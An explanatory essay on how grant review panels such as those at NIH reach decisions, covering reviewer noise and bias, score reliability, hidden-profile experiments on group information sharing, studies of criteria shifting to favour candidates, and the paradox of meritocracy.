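# Small-group decision making and the limits of neutral judgement in the review of research proposals

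## How a grant panel decides, and what a neutral decision would be

Funders award most competitive research money through peer review, in which researchers judge other researchers' work. An applicant writes a proposal, and the funder sends it to reviewers, who read and score it. In many cases a panel, a small committee of experts, then meets to decide the final scores. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, estimate that more than 95 per cent of academic medical research funding passes through peer review.

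Funders tell reviewers to reward merit, meaning the qualities named in the funder's criteria, such as an important question and a sound method. A decision that depended only on merit would be neutral. Social psychologists who study committees have argued that neutral decisions are very hard to achieve. Whether they are right depends on what happens in panel meetings and on what "neutral" means.

### One round at the National Institutes of Health

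The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around 50 billion dollars a year on health research, about 80 per cent of it through competitive grants, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). A lapse in federal funding stopped NIH reviews in autumn 2025. The NIH Center for Scientific Review (2026), which runs many of the panels, had rescheduled 567 meetings by late November, with 18,900 reviewers and more than 30,000 proposals in total, or about 33 reviewers and 53 proposals a meeting.

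When a panel of 33 people reviews 53 proposals, nobody expects every member to read every proposal closely. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members are assigned to review each proposal, and they write critiques and enter preliminary scores before the meeting. The other members also vote, but they mostly have to rely on what the assigned reviewers report.

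Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force for most research grants since January 2025, an assigned reviewer gives two criterion scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), one for the importance of the research and one for its rigour and feasibility. The reviewer does not score the applicant's expertise and resources, but marks them as sufficient or explains what is missing. Before 2025, reviewers also scored the applicant and the institution separately. NIH dropped those scores to keep general reputation from influencing the result.

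The reviewer also gives an overall score, which NIH calls "overall impact", for how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. No formula produces this score, and NIH's guidance (2025) tells reviewers not to average the criterion scores. The overall score should be no better than the score for importance, since good methods cannot make an unimportant project important. The guidance also forbids reviewers to weigh the general reputation of the applicant or the institution. If the team's expertise is adequate, reviewers may not add praise for it.

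NIH then sets aside the proposals with the weakest preliminary scores, a step known as triage. The panel normally discusses the better half, but at present it discusses fewer. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the share at 30 to 35 per cent for the round leading up to January 2027, for which NIH had already received more than 35,000 proposals. Proposals that the panel votes into the middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed". NIH's *My Application Was Scored as "Competitive But Not Discussed" During Review* (2026) explains that these proposals get written critiques but no overall score, and that NIH staff may still recommend them for funding.

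For each proposal the panel discusses, the chair follows a script. Members with a conflict of interest, meaning a tie to the applicant that they must declare, leave the room or go to a virtual waiting area. The assigned reviewers state their preliminary scores aloud. One speaks for three or four minutes and the others for two or three each, and then anyone may ask questions or disagree. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the aim is clarity, not consensus. The assigned reviewers then state their final scores, and the lowest and highest of these set a range. Members who want to vote outside the range must give a reason, unless they took part in the discussion, and they may not reopen it. NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) allows about 15 minutes for the whole process for a standard research grant.

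Everyone then votes privately, in whole numbers. The overall score is the average vote, rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases. An average of 1.34 becomes 13.

At a mock panel that NIH held during its 2022–2023 grants conference, under the older criteria, the three assigned reviewers opened with scores of 2, 3 and 5. The reviewer who gave the 5 objected to the controls in the animal experiments, the part closest to her own field. Before the panel discussed the science, she also said that she had read the other critiques and would probably change her score. The final scores were 2, 2 and 3, and the chair announced a range of 2 to 3. A 4 or a 5 from another member, which would have fallen within the opening spread, was now outside the range. The mean of the three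 scores had moved from 3.3 to 2.3, a difference of ten points on the final scale. The participants were there to teach procedure, so the example isn't evidence of how often real reviewers give way, but it does show that the votes, though private, are not independent.

Before each meeting, staff at the NIH Center for Scientific Review look for any reviewer whose scores are out of step with the others and alert the chair, who makes sure the panel discusses the difference. Chairs also learn to bring in other members when discussion is one-sided. These safeguards probably work better against one eccentric reviewer than against three who share a mistaken view.

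At NIH, staff draw up a funding plan from the panel's scores and critiques, and the leaders of each institute, not the panel, decide what to fund. Many funders use a funding line, a rank or score above which they fund proposals. NIH told its institutes in November 2025 to stop relying on one, and has since proposed to withhold overall scores.

Other funders do nearly every part of this differently. The four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied score proposals from 1 to 7, with 7 the best, and assign two to nine reviewers to each. Some use outside experts chosen for the topic, while others rely on panel members, who more often have to score work outside their own field.

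### Two tests of a neutral decision

A neutral decision on a proposal would be the same if a different applicant had submitted it or a different but equally qualified panel had reviewed it.

Swapping the applicant is a fair test of neutrality only if both applicants are equally able to carry out the project. NIH's criteria include whether the team can do the work, so a plan for a large clinical trial may rightly fare worse when it comes from someone who has never run one.

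The ideal behind these tests is old. In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert K. Merton included universalism among the norms of science, the principle that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. Another norm was disinterestedness. Merton thought that scientists' self-interest was kept in check by having to answer to expert colleagues, not by their being more selfless than other people. NIH's ban on weighing reputation applies universalism, and its conflict-of-interest rules support disinterestedness.

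Bias makes a decision change when the applicants are swapped. It is error that consistently favours or disfavours a kind of applicant, topic or proposal. Noise, which makes a decision change when the panels are swapped, is unwanted variation in judgements of the same proposal, with no consistent direction. Either can occur without the other. A panel that rolled dice would be noisy but unbiased, while one whose members all marked down small universities by exactly one point would be biased but could be perfectly consistent. They also need different remedies, because adding reviewers averages out noise but does not correct a prejudice that all of them hold.

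Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise into three kinds, a scheme that Hesselberg and colleagues apply to grants:

- Level noise comes from reviewers who are harsher or milder than their colleagues across the board. If one reviewer gives 5s where others give 3s, the proposals that happen to land on that desk suffer, whatever is in them.
- Pattern noise belongs to the pairing of a reviewer with a proposal. One reviewer distrusts animal studies and is generous to clinical trials; a colleague is the reverse. Their average marks may be identical.
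- Occasion noise arises within one person. A reviewer who gives a proposal a 3 on a fresh morning might have given it a 4 late in the day, after five excellent ones.

In the Norwegian records, which cover 89,284 reviews of 24,690 proposals, scores differed from the mean for their proposal by an average of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in the size of this gap. The proposals themselves accounted for 24.1 per cent, and 55.2 per cent was a residual that none of the variables explained. A funder will therefore gain little from seeking out its eccentric reviewers. It is not known how much of the residual is pattern noise and how much is occasion noise, because a reviewer normally scores a proposal only once.

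Some of this scatter may not be unwanted, since reviewers bring different knowledge and some proposals are open to honest dispute. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected experts chosen for their subject knowledge to agree more than panel members did, but the experts disagreed more, by about 15 per cent of the average gap. They may have seen more to disagree about. A funder can reasonably want that variety of opinion, but it has little reason to want the award to depend on which reviewers were present that day. To the applicant, a rejection based on a defensible minority view looks much like one based on carelessness.

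### Reliability, validity and the arithmetic of panels

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgements of the same proposals agree. Validity is how closely the scores track the quality the funder wants to measure. Noise lowers reliability, whereas bias lowers validity and can leave reliability unchanged or even raise it.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. A value of 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly on every proposal, and 0 means that knowing which proposal a score belongs to gives no clue to the score. Researchers commonly count 0.75 as good, and single reviewers fall far short of it. Guthrie and colleagues cite values of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23 for different fields, and 0.80 from one outlying study. Hesselberg and colleagues found values between 0.18 and 0.29 at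 the four funders they studied.

Averaging several reviewers helps. Charles Spearman and William Brown, two British psychologists, each worked out by how much in 1910. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the total variance of single scores is 1, a share r comes from differences between proposals and the remaining 1 − r is scatter. Averaging over k reviewers leaves the differences between proposals unchanged and, if the reviewers err independently, divides the scatter by k. The proposals' share of the variance in the averaged scores is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula.

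The Kavli Trust, one of the Norwegian funders, and the Austrian Science Fund both have r = 0.26. With three reviewers, R is 0.78 / 1.52, or about 0.51, so nearly half of the variation in the average score does not come from differences between the proposals. R is 0.74 with eight reviewers and passes 0.75 only with nine, when it is 0.76.

NIH requires three reviewers, fewer than the formula gives. The votes of the thirty or so other panel members do not make up the shortfall, because the formula counts only independent judgements, and those members have all heard the same three reviewers and seen the same announced range of scores. This is one reason researchers have also measured agreement between whole panels.

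A low intraclass correlation can mean that reviewers disagree a lot, or that the proposals are too alike to rank. In the Norwegian data, reviewers' scores were closest at the Foundation Dam, a health charity, where they were on average 0.54 points from the mean, yet its intraclass correlation was the lowest of the four, at 0.18. At the Kavli Trust the average gap was 1.00, but the intraclass correlation was higher, at 0.26. Kavli's scores were far more spread out overall, so differences between proposals were easier to distinguish from disagreement between reviewers. Triage tends to make the remaining proposals more alike, and so harder to rank, because it removes the weak ones.

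A high intraclass correlation does not guarantee that scores reflect merit, because reviewers can share a prejudice. Suppose that r, the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer, is 0.26, and that all of the variation between proposals initially reflects merit. Half of the applicants work at famous universities, and the two halves have equal merit. If every reviewer then favours the famous half by one standard deviation of the original scores, this adds 0.25 to the variance between proposals. Because the reviewers share this prejudice, the intraclass correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.41 for a single reviewer and from 0.76 to 0.86 for an average of nine. But the correlation between that average and merit falls from 0.87 to 0.66, so a funder that tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that its reviewing had improved.

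Prejudice against a kind of proposal is even harder to detect. If every qualified reviewer undervalues novel work, a novel proposal will fare just as badly under another applicant's name or before another panel, so the biased decision will pass both tests. Guthrie and colleagues found suggestive evidence of such a bias against innovative research. Passing the tests therefore does not prove that a decision is neutral, though failing them can show that it is not. Proving neutrality also requires knowing about validity.

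Validity is difficult to study because nobody knows the proposals' true merits, so researchers mostly compare scores with the papers and citations that followed. Guthrie and colleagues cite six studies that found no association and two that found a weak one. These results may understate reviewers' ability. Funders can usually follow up only the projects they supported, nearly all of which scored well, and such a narrow range of scores would predict little even if reviewers were quite good at judging proposals. Citations are also only a rough measure of quality. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists whose work the review cites, hold that reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30 per cent of proposals but not the top 10.

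### The claim that neutrality is very hard to achieve

Warren Thorngate, Robyn Dawes and Margaret Foddy set out the social psychologists' case in *Judging Merit* (2009), a book that covers jobs, university admissions, prizes and figure skating as well as grants. They define rewarding merit as rewarding people for what they know or do, not for who they are or whom they know. Bias lets status, connections or quirks of the judge's thinking influence the decision. The authors compare judging merit to predicting whether a prisoner will stay out of jail on parole or a student will succeed in medical school. Judging merit and making such predictions are both difficult, and both require weighing many characteristics at once, which people do poorly in their heads.

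Thorngate, Dawes and Foddy do not treat a committee as a cure for the flaws of individual judgement. Its members judge by the same psychological mechanisms as a person judging alone, and averaging their judgements does not remove a mistake they share. Discussion can make things worse, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons. People take what others say as information, and may then keep what they know to themselves. Social pressure also silences people who fear disapproval. Either way, the group ends up with fewer independent opinions than it has members, so the Spearman-Brown formula overestimates how reliable its combined judgement is.

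Thorngate, Dawes and Foddy add that small biases and errors can greatly affect who wins, especially in large competitions. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a bias raises some applicants' scores by a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of the other applicants are funded, a favoured applicant has a 58 per cent chance, a modest advantage. If 10 per cent of the others are funded, the favoured applicant's chance is 14 per cent. If 1 per cent are funded, it is about 1.7 per cent, which is two thirds higher than the others' chance. Thorngate and Carroll (1990), in *Tests versus contests*, had gone further, arguing that fair contests become unfair as they grow because the number of contestants defeats attempts to apply consistent and fair criteria. The shrinking share of proposals discussed at NIH looks like a mild case of this.

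"Very hard to achieve" is a slippery phrase, however, and people who agree with it may believe quite different things.

The claim that perfect neutrality is unattainable is almost certainly true but not very interesting. With r = 0.26, even a hundred independent reviewers would reach a reliability of only 0.97, and adding more would not remove a bias they share.

A more serious charge is that the panels funders use today are badly biased. This is a claim about the size and direction of errors in their judgements, so evidence of noise does not support it. Supporting evidence would be cases in which the same proposal fares differently under different names, or in which one group of applicants scores worse than another after fairly accounting for the quality of the work.

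Some evidence counts against the boldest reading, which is that no change to a funder's criteria, reviewers or way of combining scores would bring awards much closer to merit. This reading matters most in practice, because a funder that believed it would have no reason to change anything. In data from Hesselberg and colleagues, the average gap between reviewers narrowed at a rate of about 12 per cent in ten years, and reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed slightly less than those without one. Hesselberg and colleagues still lean part of the way toward the boldest reading, since they expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only incremental gains in reliability.

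## Hidden-profile experiments, in which groups overlook what only one member knows

Funders convene panels partly because several experts together know more than any one of them. A panel benefits from this only if its members tell each other what they know. To test whether groups do this, social psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

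### Choosing a student president

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the experiment that began this line of work. Students at Miami University were asked to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each profile contained 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good facts and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The students read about the candidates, privately noted a preference, handed the descriptions back and met in groups of four to agree on a choice.

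In some groups every member read all the facts, while in others each of the four members read only some, though together they held them all. Members of the second kind of group saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each member. In one version they also saw all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

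When every member had all the facts, 15 of 18 groups (83 per cent) chose A. When each member had only some of the facts, 7 of 38 groups (18 per cent) did. Among the students whose descriptions favoured B, support for him rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. The seven partly informed groups that chose A all included at least two members who had favoured him from the start. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had begun with at least as much support as any other candidate.

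"Best" here means only best supported by the facts the group held. Stasser and Titus did not claim that A was correct in any other sense.

### The arithmetic with three reviewers

Stasser and Titus give an example for a group of three that can easily be adapted to proposals. Suppose that proposal A has seven strengths and proposal B has four, and that all eleven count equally. All three reviewers know B's four strengths and one of A's. Each reviewer also knows two strengths of A that the others do not.

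| | Known strengths of A | Known strengths of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

The three reviewers all reach the same wrong judgement. If the knowledge was divided among them by chance, the error is noise, and another panel might well have chosen A. But if A draws on three fields and every panel has one specialist from each, the error is bias, because every panel will tend to make the same mistake and proposals that cross fields will consistently lose out.

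Groups rarely correct this, even though it would take very little discussion. If each reviewer mentioned just one of the two strengths of A that only they knew, all three would know of five strengths in A and four in B.

### Why the facts stay hidden

Chance is part of the explanation, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each reviewer mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average the discussion then covers 2.6 of B's four strengths and 2.5 of A's seven, even if no reviewer is prejudiced. Adding members who know only the common facts makes the imbalance worse. With eight people in the room, the probability rises to 0.94 for a common fact and stays at 0.3 for a private one.

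Groups also give more weight to common facts once someone has mentioned them, because other members can confirm them, while only one person can vouch for a private fact. People judge facts that others confirm to be more accurate and more relevant. They also think better of the person who mentions them, as Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman showed in three experiments in *Mutual Enhancement*.

A third obstacle is that members argue for the option they preferred at the start and discount what contradicts it, even when all the information has been shared. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) isolated this effect in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* by testing people individually. They divided the facts about three candidates for a professorship among three lists, each of which made an inferior candidate look best. Sixteen students read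 one list, stated a preference and then received the other two. Only 25 per cent chose the best candidate, although they had every fact in writing and faced no social pressure from a group. Of 18 students who received all three lists at once and did not state an early preference, 78 per cent chose the best candidate.

The samples are small, and the students who chose early may have trusted their first list more because it was given to them as "your information". Still, the gap is very wide. Faulmüller and colleagues' explanation is that people acting in good faith examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with their opinion, and so find more wrong with it.

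Real groups of three, with one list per member, did worse still: 1 in 15 succeeded. Faulmüller and colleagues worked out how much of that failure would survive a perfect exchange of facts, given that a quarter of individuals reach the right answer once they have everything. If the majority decides, the share of groups that succeed is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

If a single member who has the right answer can always persuade the others, it is

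1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Even if members shared all their information and persuasion worked ideally, about four groups in ten would still choose badly. More discussion is not enough if members made up their minds beforehand.

Groups seem to do even worse when members announce those preferences early. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which some groups exchanged facts before preferences and others exchanged preferences first. Forty per cent of the groups that began with facts found the best option, compared with 7 per cent of those that began with preferences.

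### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with the share of private facts the group brought out, and at 0.25 with how far its discussion concentrated on private facts. The share of private facts brought out thus accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in quality.

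*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, found that teams that shared more information performed better on every type of task compared. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time discussing facts they all knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. A later meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, is much narrower. It pools nine of its authors' own studies, mostly of people deciding alone, to look for differences between men and women.

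The figure of eight times describes tasks that experimenters designed to mislead, and it does not measure how often real committees face such tasks. If members' private facts favour the same option as the facts they all know, they start with the right preference, and sharing information poorly does little harm. Perhaps most funding decisions are like that, but these experiments cannot show whether they are.

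### Known experts and real disagreement

Groups do better when they know who knows what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery and divided the clues among the members. Groups whose members all learned who had extra information about each suspect mentioned more of the private clues and named the culprit more often. Telling only the expert, in private, did not help, because the rest of the group has to know whom to ask. In a related experiment, which its researchers describe on the website Social Science Space, groups discussed private information much more thoroughly if a majority of members knew the expert's identity from the start than if half or fewer did.

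Disagreement also helps, though it took researchers two decades to show this properly. In one version of their experiment, Stasser and Titus split members between B and C, expecting the argument to bring out A's merits, but only 12 per cent of those groups chose A, against 24 per cent where the facts pushed everyone towards B. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) got a more hopeful result in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, using a task close to academic life, the choice of a new professor. Half of the groups whose three members each preferred a different candidate chose the best one, while groups that began in agreement never did. With only three candidates, however, one member of each divided group must have preferred the best one from the start, and that member's presence, rather than the disagreement, may explain the result.

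In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 three-person groups choose among four candidates, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that started united behind a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started divided did significantly better even when nobody's first choice was right, and better still when one member's was. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

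Staged disagreement is a weaker substitute. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member whose duty is to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely but had more personal conflict. Nicholson and colleagues note that when other researchers assigned each member a candidate to defend, groups shared more private facts but made no better decisions. One would expect this if people discount facts that go against their first choice.

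### Groupthink

The idea that groups suppress disagreement is better known as "groupthink", a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s for an excessive striving for agreement, in which members stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His best-known case is the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. According to the textbook chapter *Working Groups*, President Kennedy and a close-knit circle of advisers relied on Cuban exiles and a selective reading of intelligence, and those who doubted the plan struggled to be heard. Janis mainly blamed cohesion, the members' attachment to the group.

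Famous failures are poor evidence that cohesion causes bad decisions, since cohesive groups also make good decisions that get less attention. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that much groupthink research relies on ratings made in hindsight, and that raters' own theories of what makes a group succeed may bias those ratings. James Esser reviewed the research in 1998 and found only weak support for cohesion as the cause.

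Some experiments suggest that closeness can help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups another murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when each member held some clues alone, groups that included people who knew each other did better. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled what they knew. Familiarity is not quite the same as cohesion, but Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams that shared more information were also more cohesive. A funder worried about groupthink should therefore worry less about whether its panel members get on than about whether they all arrive with the same opinion.

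### How much of this carries over to a grant panel

Most of these experiments used students with nothing at stake beyond a course credit or a cinema ticket, but the bias towards common facts also appears among professionals. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior business executives look up information about job candidates for themselves. The executives still mentioned common facts more than private ones, though apparently for different reasons than in the laboratory. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on doctors' meetings in children's cardiology, reports that clinical teams make more wrong diagnoses when a case contains a hidden profile. It also notes that Lu, Yuan and McLeod found online groups as good as face-to-face ones at sharing private facts, which offers some reassurance for panels that meet by video.

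A grant panel has safeguards that the student groups lacked. Any member can read the proposal, so the strengths it describes need not remain known to only one person. At NIH, the assigned reviewers record facts in their critiques, whether or not anyone raises them in discussion, and the whole panel knows who these reviewers are. Members also vote separately, while the laboratory groups had to agree on one answer.

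These defences are weaker than they look, because most members still depend on the assigned reviewers. A reviewer may also know something relevant that isn't written down, such as that a technique failed in two other laboratories. Van Arensbergen, Van der Weijden and Van den Besselaar, in *The selection of talent as a group process*, point out that funders choose panel members to cover a broad range of subjects, so no member is an expert on every proposal. The panel knows from the assignments who has read a proposal closely, but not who knows about the statistics or the animal model. If that person is one of the thirty other members, the panel may not know whom to ask.

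NIH's check for out-of-step scores would not help in the worked example, because all three reviewers agree. Triage could make the problem worse. If each reviewer sees only some of a proposal's strengths, each will give it a mediocre preliminary score, and the panel may then set it aside without the discussion that could have brought those strengths together.

Early preferences are the obstacle that written critiques are least likely to remove. NIH reviewers arrive with preliminary scores, much like Faulmüller's students after their first list, and announce them before discussing the proposal. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's result suggests a cheap change that a funder could test: reviewers could describe strengths and weaknesses before giving their scores. This would probably help less than it did in the laboratory, because the reviewers would still have their own first scores in mind.

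## Police-chief experiments, in which criteria of merit shift to suit a candidate

People who have formed an opinion find fault with facts that contradict it, as Faulmüller's students did with the lists they read last. They can also accept every fact but change how much weight they give each one. A committee choosing between candidates with different strengths has to decide which strengths matter most. If its members decide this after seeing the candidates, they can choose the strengths their favourite has.

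### Street experience or education

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In their first experiment, each participant assessed an applicant for police chief who was described as either streetwise or educated. The streetwise applicant was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but lacked formal education. The educated applicant had administrative experience but knew less of the street. Each description carried a man's name for some participants and a woman's for others. The researchers also separated male from female evaluators, which makes eight groups, as Albiston showed University of California staff concerned with hiring in *Empirically-Based Search Practices* (2012).

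Participants saw the same strengths and weaknesses in the man and the woman. But when judging what the job required, they gave more weight to the strengths the man had, and did not do the same for the woman. The participants who shifted the criteria most in men's favour also thought themselves the most objective. In a second experiment, about a post as professor of women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in the woman's favour.

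In a third experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and among these participants the discrimination disappeared. If people's ratings of importance had only been excuses made up after choosing, committing to criteria early should have made no difference to the choice.

In a second paper, published in 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether feeling objective makes people discriminate more. Before showing participants the applicants, they prompted some to think about their own objectivity. These participants relied more on any sexist beliefs they held and on stereotypes the researchers had just brought to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that people who feel objective treat their own belief in something as a reason to think it true.

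### How the criteria move

On this account, a judge first leans towards one candidate, perhaps because the candidate fits a stereotype of the job. The judge then considers what the job requires with that candidate's strengths in mind, and those strengths seem important. The favourite wins on the resulting criteria, and the decision feels impartial because the judge has applied a standard.

A small shift in the weights given to experience and education can change which candidate a judge prefers. Suppose a streetwise candidate deserves 8 out of 10 for experience and 4 for education, and an educated candidate deserves the reverse. A judge who gives experience 60 per cent of the weight and education 40 per cent scores the streetwise candidate 6.4 and the educated one 5.6. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Both sets of weights are defensible, so nobody can point to a mistake. But if one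 candidate is better on both counts, that candidate comes out ahead whatever the weights. Shifting criteria therefore matter most when candidates have mixed strengths, as proposals near a funding line often do.

A funder would struggle to find this bias in its criterion scores, since a reviewer can score every criterion honestly and still favour one applicant in the overall score. NIH tells reviewers not to average the criterion scores, so each reviewer decides how to weight them. To look for the bias, a funder would have to check whether proposals with the same criterion scores get different overall scores depending on who submitted them.

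Sociologists had already described a different way to favour a candidate, which they call a double standard. The criterion and its weight stay the same, but the judge demands more evidence from one group than from another. In an experiment that Martha Foschi and two colleagues published in 1994, students chose between a man and a woman for an engineering job, one of whom had a slightly better record. Male students chose the candidate with the better record more often when that candidate was the man. They still counted grades, but they needed better ones from a woman. Agreeing on the criteria in advance would not prevent this unless the judge also committed to how much evidence is enough.

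### The replications

Uhlmann and Cohen divided small samples among many groups, which left few people in each. Uhlmann later helped repeat the work on a much larger scale, with the predictions registered beforehand, in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020). This study combined materials from the first police-chief experiment and one of the 2007 experiments. None of the original effects reappeared, and several results were in the opposite direction.

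Male evaluators favoured the female applicant by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. Making men feel objective led them to rate women more favourably. The team had asked 194 researchers to predict the results, and 184 expected the men to discriminate against women. In the whole sample, the applicant's sex did not affect how much weight participants gave to each criterion.

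In another failed replication, *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated one of the 2007 experiments with male students in Japan and found no significant effects.

Public attitudes may have changed in the fifteen years between the original experiments and the large replication, and participants may have learned what such studies test. Tierney and colleagues found that people who had taken part in similar studies were more inclined to favour women, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. They think men's fear of looking sexist explains the results better than ideology does, because it was the men who favoured women. A reviewer scoring a real proposal in private has less reason to worry about looking sexist to a researcher, so the replication is weak evidence that reviewers favour women.

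The mechanism may hold even if the original finding does not. Participants who thought themselves especially objective again adjusted the criteria, but this time in favour of women, as one would expect if criteria follow preferences and the preference had reversed. The result contradicts Uhlmann and Cohen's theory but fits a rival theory that the team had set out to test, in which opposition to sexism leads people to favour women. It comes from only part of the sample, so it needs a separate test.

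An experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, provides better evidence that committing to criteria helps. Participants read about supposed studies of whether children do better in day care or at home. The studies used different methods and reached different conclusions. Participants who read the results first tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. When others had to say which method was more valid before seeing any results, this tendency disappeared. The task resembles grant review more than hiring a police chief does, because reviewers also judge whether a method is sound.

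The reanalysis gives a different explanation for why standards shift. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, and so had reason to hope that they were wrong. They still favoured the method that supported their belief. A reviewer may therefore shift a standard without wanting anyone in particular to win, because a method looks more trustworthy when it gives the expected answer.

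### Why judges think themselves impartial

People tend to see bias in others and miss it in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces it to two main sources besides ordinary vanity. First, people look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, although bias mostly works outside awareness. When they find no prejudice there, they conclude that they have none. Second, people assume they see reality directly, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

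A general admission of bias does not help much. In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) found that people were readier to call themselves biased in the abstract than in any specific case. People also saw their own personal connection to an issue as a source of insight, but saw the same kind of connection as a source of bias in those who disagreed with them. A grant reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant could easily mistake that connection for expertise. Funders therefore have good reason to define conflicts of interest by rule rather than ask reviewers whether they feel able to be fair.

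Pronin notes that people continue to make unwarranted claims of objectivity even after learning how common bias is. A funder should therefore expect little from telling reviewers about bias without also changing how they score proposals.

### When an employer praises merit

If feeling objective encourages bias, an organisation could increase bias by announcing that it rewards only merit. Castilla and Benard (2010) call this the paradox of meritocracy in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*.

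The idea grew out of Emilio Castilla's earlier study of a large service company that had begun to tie pay to performance. Supervisors rated their staff, and more senior managers then used the ratings to award rises and bonuses. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States got smaller rises than white men with the same ratings, in the same job and under the same supervisor. The bias came in when managers turned ratings into money. But Castilla had records only from after the change, so he could not tell whether the gap existed because of the merit system or in spite of it.

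Castilla and Benard ran three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience. Participants read performance reviews of several employees at an invented company and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. The researchers varied the employees' sex and whether the company's stated values stressed merit. In all three experiments, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman when the values stressed merit. When the values did not stress merit, women received the same bonuses as men and in some experiments larger ones, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Castilla works. Female participants favoured men as much as male participants did.

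The size of the paradox depends partly on that comparison. Where women did better without the merit message, the message moved participants from favouring one sex to favouring the other, which is a larger change than a move from fairness to bias. Castilla and Benard did not test why the message had this effect. They suggest that talk of merit makes people feel they are fair and so less careful, and they cite Uhlmann and Cohen's work in support. The effect of feeling objective has since failed to replicate, which weakens their explanation, although their result may still be right.

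Telling people to be fair can also change the reasons they give for a choice without changing the choice itself. *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* describes an experiment in which participants preferred a younger job applicant to an older one. Reminding them to treat applicants equitably did not reduce this preference, but it did lead them to say that expertise had mattered more and age less. When a funder asks reviewers to explain their scores, a change of rules may likewise improve the explanations but leave the scores as they were.

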